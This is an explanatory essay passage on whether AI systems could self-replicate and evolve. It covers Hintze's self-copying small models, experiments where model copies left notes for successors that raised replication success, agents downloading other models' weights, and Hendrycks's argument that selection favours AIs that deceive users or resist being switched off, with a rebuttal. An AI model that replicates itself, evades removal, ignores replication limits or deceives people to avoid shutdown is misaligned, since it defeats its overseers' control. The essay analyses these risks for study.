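Hintze, who studies artificial life at Dalarna University in Sweden, built tiny language models that vary as they copy themselves. Each model outputs a short program that, when run, trains a new model to output the same program. The model chooses each character partly at random, so it sometimes makes a mistake, which the next model learns. As in von Neumann's design, the process uses the description twice, both as the program that runs and as the text that the new model learns. The surrounding software, which Hintze calls "the box", supplies the computing power and runs the programs.

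He let 100 of these models compete for a fixed amount of computing. After 16 generations, the share of offspring that were exact copies rose from 5.5% to 92%, because better copiers left more working descendants. In another experiment, he chose the offspring that best played a simple game of catching falling blocks. After 107 generations, the program contained a perfect strategy, although the starting program had played no better than chance.

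Hintze ran 400 populations of models that copied their own weights with random changes, at four mutation rates. At the highest rate, most populations died out, but 12 survived by damaging the instruction that caused the mutations. The models in these populations then copied themselves exactly. Natural selection favored them because their offspring inherited no new faults, and without mutations they stopped evolving.

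This result is relevant to the worry that selection would remove error correction from self-replicating hardware. A machine may copy itself faster if it skips its checks, but copying a computer file exactly uses almost no resources, so selection would do little to favour less accurate copying. However, the result covers only one kind of very small model in an artificial setting.

Training each new model from scratch would provide variation, but it would take a lot of computing. Hintze tried it with a real model of 0.6 billion parameters, which generated text to train a new one. The process took about two days on a powerful graphics processor, and the copy kept only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on standard tests. Evolving a population of large models this way isn't practical at present.

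The text that travels with the weights is much easier to vary. In Anthropic's experiments, copies of a model with nine billion parameters left notes for their successors. According to Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI*, the success rate for getting the model running rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation, although the weights stayed the same. If the other stages always worked, a copy would need an average of 1.2 attempts to produce a successor, down from 2.2.

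This is Lamarckian inheritance, because each copy passes on what it has learned. The copies improved at a task the researchers had set, so this is not yet escape through evolution. Outside the laboratory, copies whose notes helped them find machines or avoid removal would leave more successors, and their notes would spread. An instruction to ignore a limit on replication could spread the same way, as could a false note that did no harm.

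Notes can only help a model use the abilities it already has, so improvement from notes may soon level off. A replicator could go further by training its weights on new text, which Hintze suggests but did not test, or by replacing them with a better model's. Some of the agents in the Palisade tests downloaded Qwen's weights from a public website instead of copying the ones on the first computer. An agent could download a newer model just as easily, and the improvements would then come from the companies that publish models.

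### Hendrycks on selection by the market

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" (2023) that AI systems can evolve even if none copies itself. He relied on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: variation, inheritance and differences in how well variants spread.

AI development can meet all three conditions for natural selection. Companies build many different systems. Developers reuse successful designs and train new models on the output of old ones, so features persist. Systems that attract customers and investment spread and displace the others.

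Hendrycks expected this competition to favour systems that act with little supervision, because a company or army that waits for human approval would fall behind one that doesn't. He also thought it would favour "selfish" systems, meaning systems whose behaviour helps them spread at the expense of humans, whatever they feel or intend. A system that deceived its users into keeping it, or made itself hard to switch off, would last longer. He doubted that AIs would have much reason to cooperate with people who were slower and less capable than they were. To counter these pressures, he proposed giving AIs better goals, limiting what they can do, and setting up institutions that encourage cooperation.

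The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in "The Selfish Machine?" (2024) that AI development is more like the domestication of animals. People have bred dogs for obedience for thousands of years, and this human-controlled evolution has not made dogs want to rule people. Developers and customers can likewise choose AI systems that are useful and docile. Boudry and Friederich agreed that AIs could become very dangerous if they went feral, reproducing and competing without human supervision.

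Their reply is convincing as long as people can see the traits they are selecting. Customers can easily tell whether a system is helpful, but less easily whether it is honest or would accept being switched off. Avida's digital organisms evolved to pass a test and then replicated quickly once it was over, and selection for apparent docility could go wrong in the same way. Competition also limits the breeders' choices, because a company that prefers a safer but less capable system may lose customers.

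The disagreement therefore depends partly on how well people can inspect AI systems, and partly on whether they can agree to reject profitable systems that are unsafe. Autonomous replication would weaken Boudry and Friederich's case because people would no longer choose which systems are copied. A worm on millions of television boxes can spread without customers, and the variants that persist are those that find new devices and survive attempts to remove them. Hendrycks's argument does not establish that this will happen, because the evolutionary pressures he describes act through companies, which have a strong interest in keeping their models' weights from escaping.

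### Chips and power

An AI replicator can supply its own description, and perhaps the skill to install it, but not the computer it runs on. Hintze notes that viruses also depend on their hosts and can still evolve, which is a good reply to people who deny that such software could count as alive. But the replicators still couldn't spread beyond the capacity of existing computers, and people would still have to make the chips and run the power stations.

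Without new hardware, the population of copies would eventually shrink. If half of the remaining suitable computers broke down every five years and nobody replaced them, about one in a thousand would be left after 50 years. The software could do enormous damage in that time. A worm that wrecked the industries it depended on would destroy its own future supply of computers, but natural selection wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because the variants that spread fastest can outcompete the others even if all of them fail later.

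People could not stop making chips to get rid of a self-copying AI, because they need the same chips for hospitals, banks and telephones. A capable AI might also earn or steal money and buy computing time from companies that did not know who the customer was. Its dependence on chips would be most useful as a control if it could run only on a few specialised processors that manufacturers could track. Smaller models weaken that control because they run on ordinary devices.

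To spread through space like the proposed interstellar probes, AI replicators would need machines that can mine, refine metals, generate power and build more machines, including chips, without human help. On Earth they might take over or buy robotic factories, but today's factories still depend on human workers and on suppliers all over the world. Away from Earth, the machines would have to do all of this with equipment compact enough to launch. The 1980 NASA team expected to import its microchips from Earth, and Alex Ellery's group has not yet reported printing working electronics from materials like those on the Moon.

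A replicator might manage with simpler electronics, but then it probably could not run a language model. Even at four bits per parameter, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model would need 108 billion bits of memory. Built from the magnetic cores Ellery proposes, that memory would fill a cube about 48 metres on each side, not counting the circuits that do the calculations. So either the factory must be able to make advanced chips, or someone must get similar abilities from a far smaller program.

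AI could help design such a factory, and could control it in places too distant for people to do so. But better software alone would not provide the mines, furnaces and chip plants. An AI replicator might travel by radio to a computer that people had already put on Mars, but it would last only as long as that computer unless machines there could build another.
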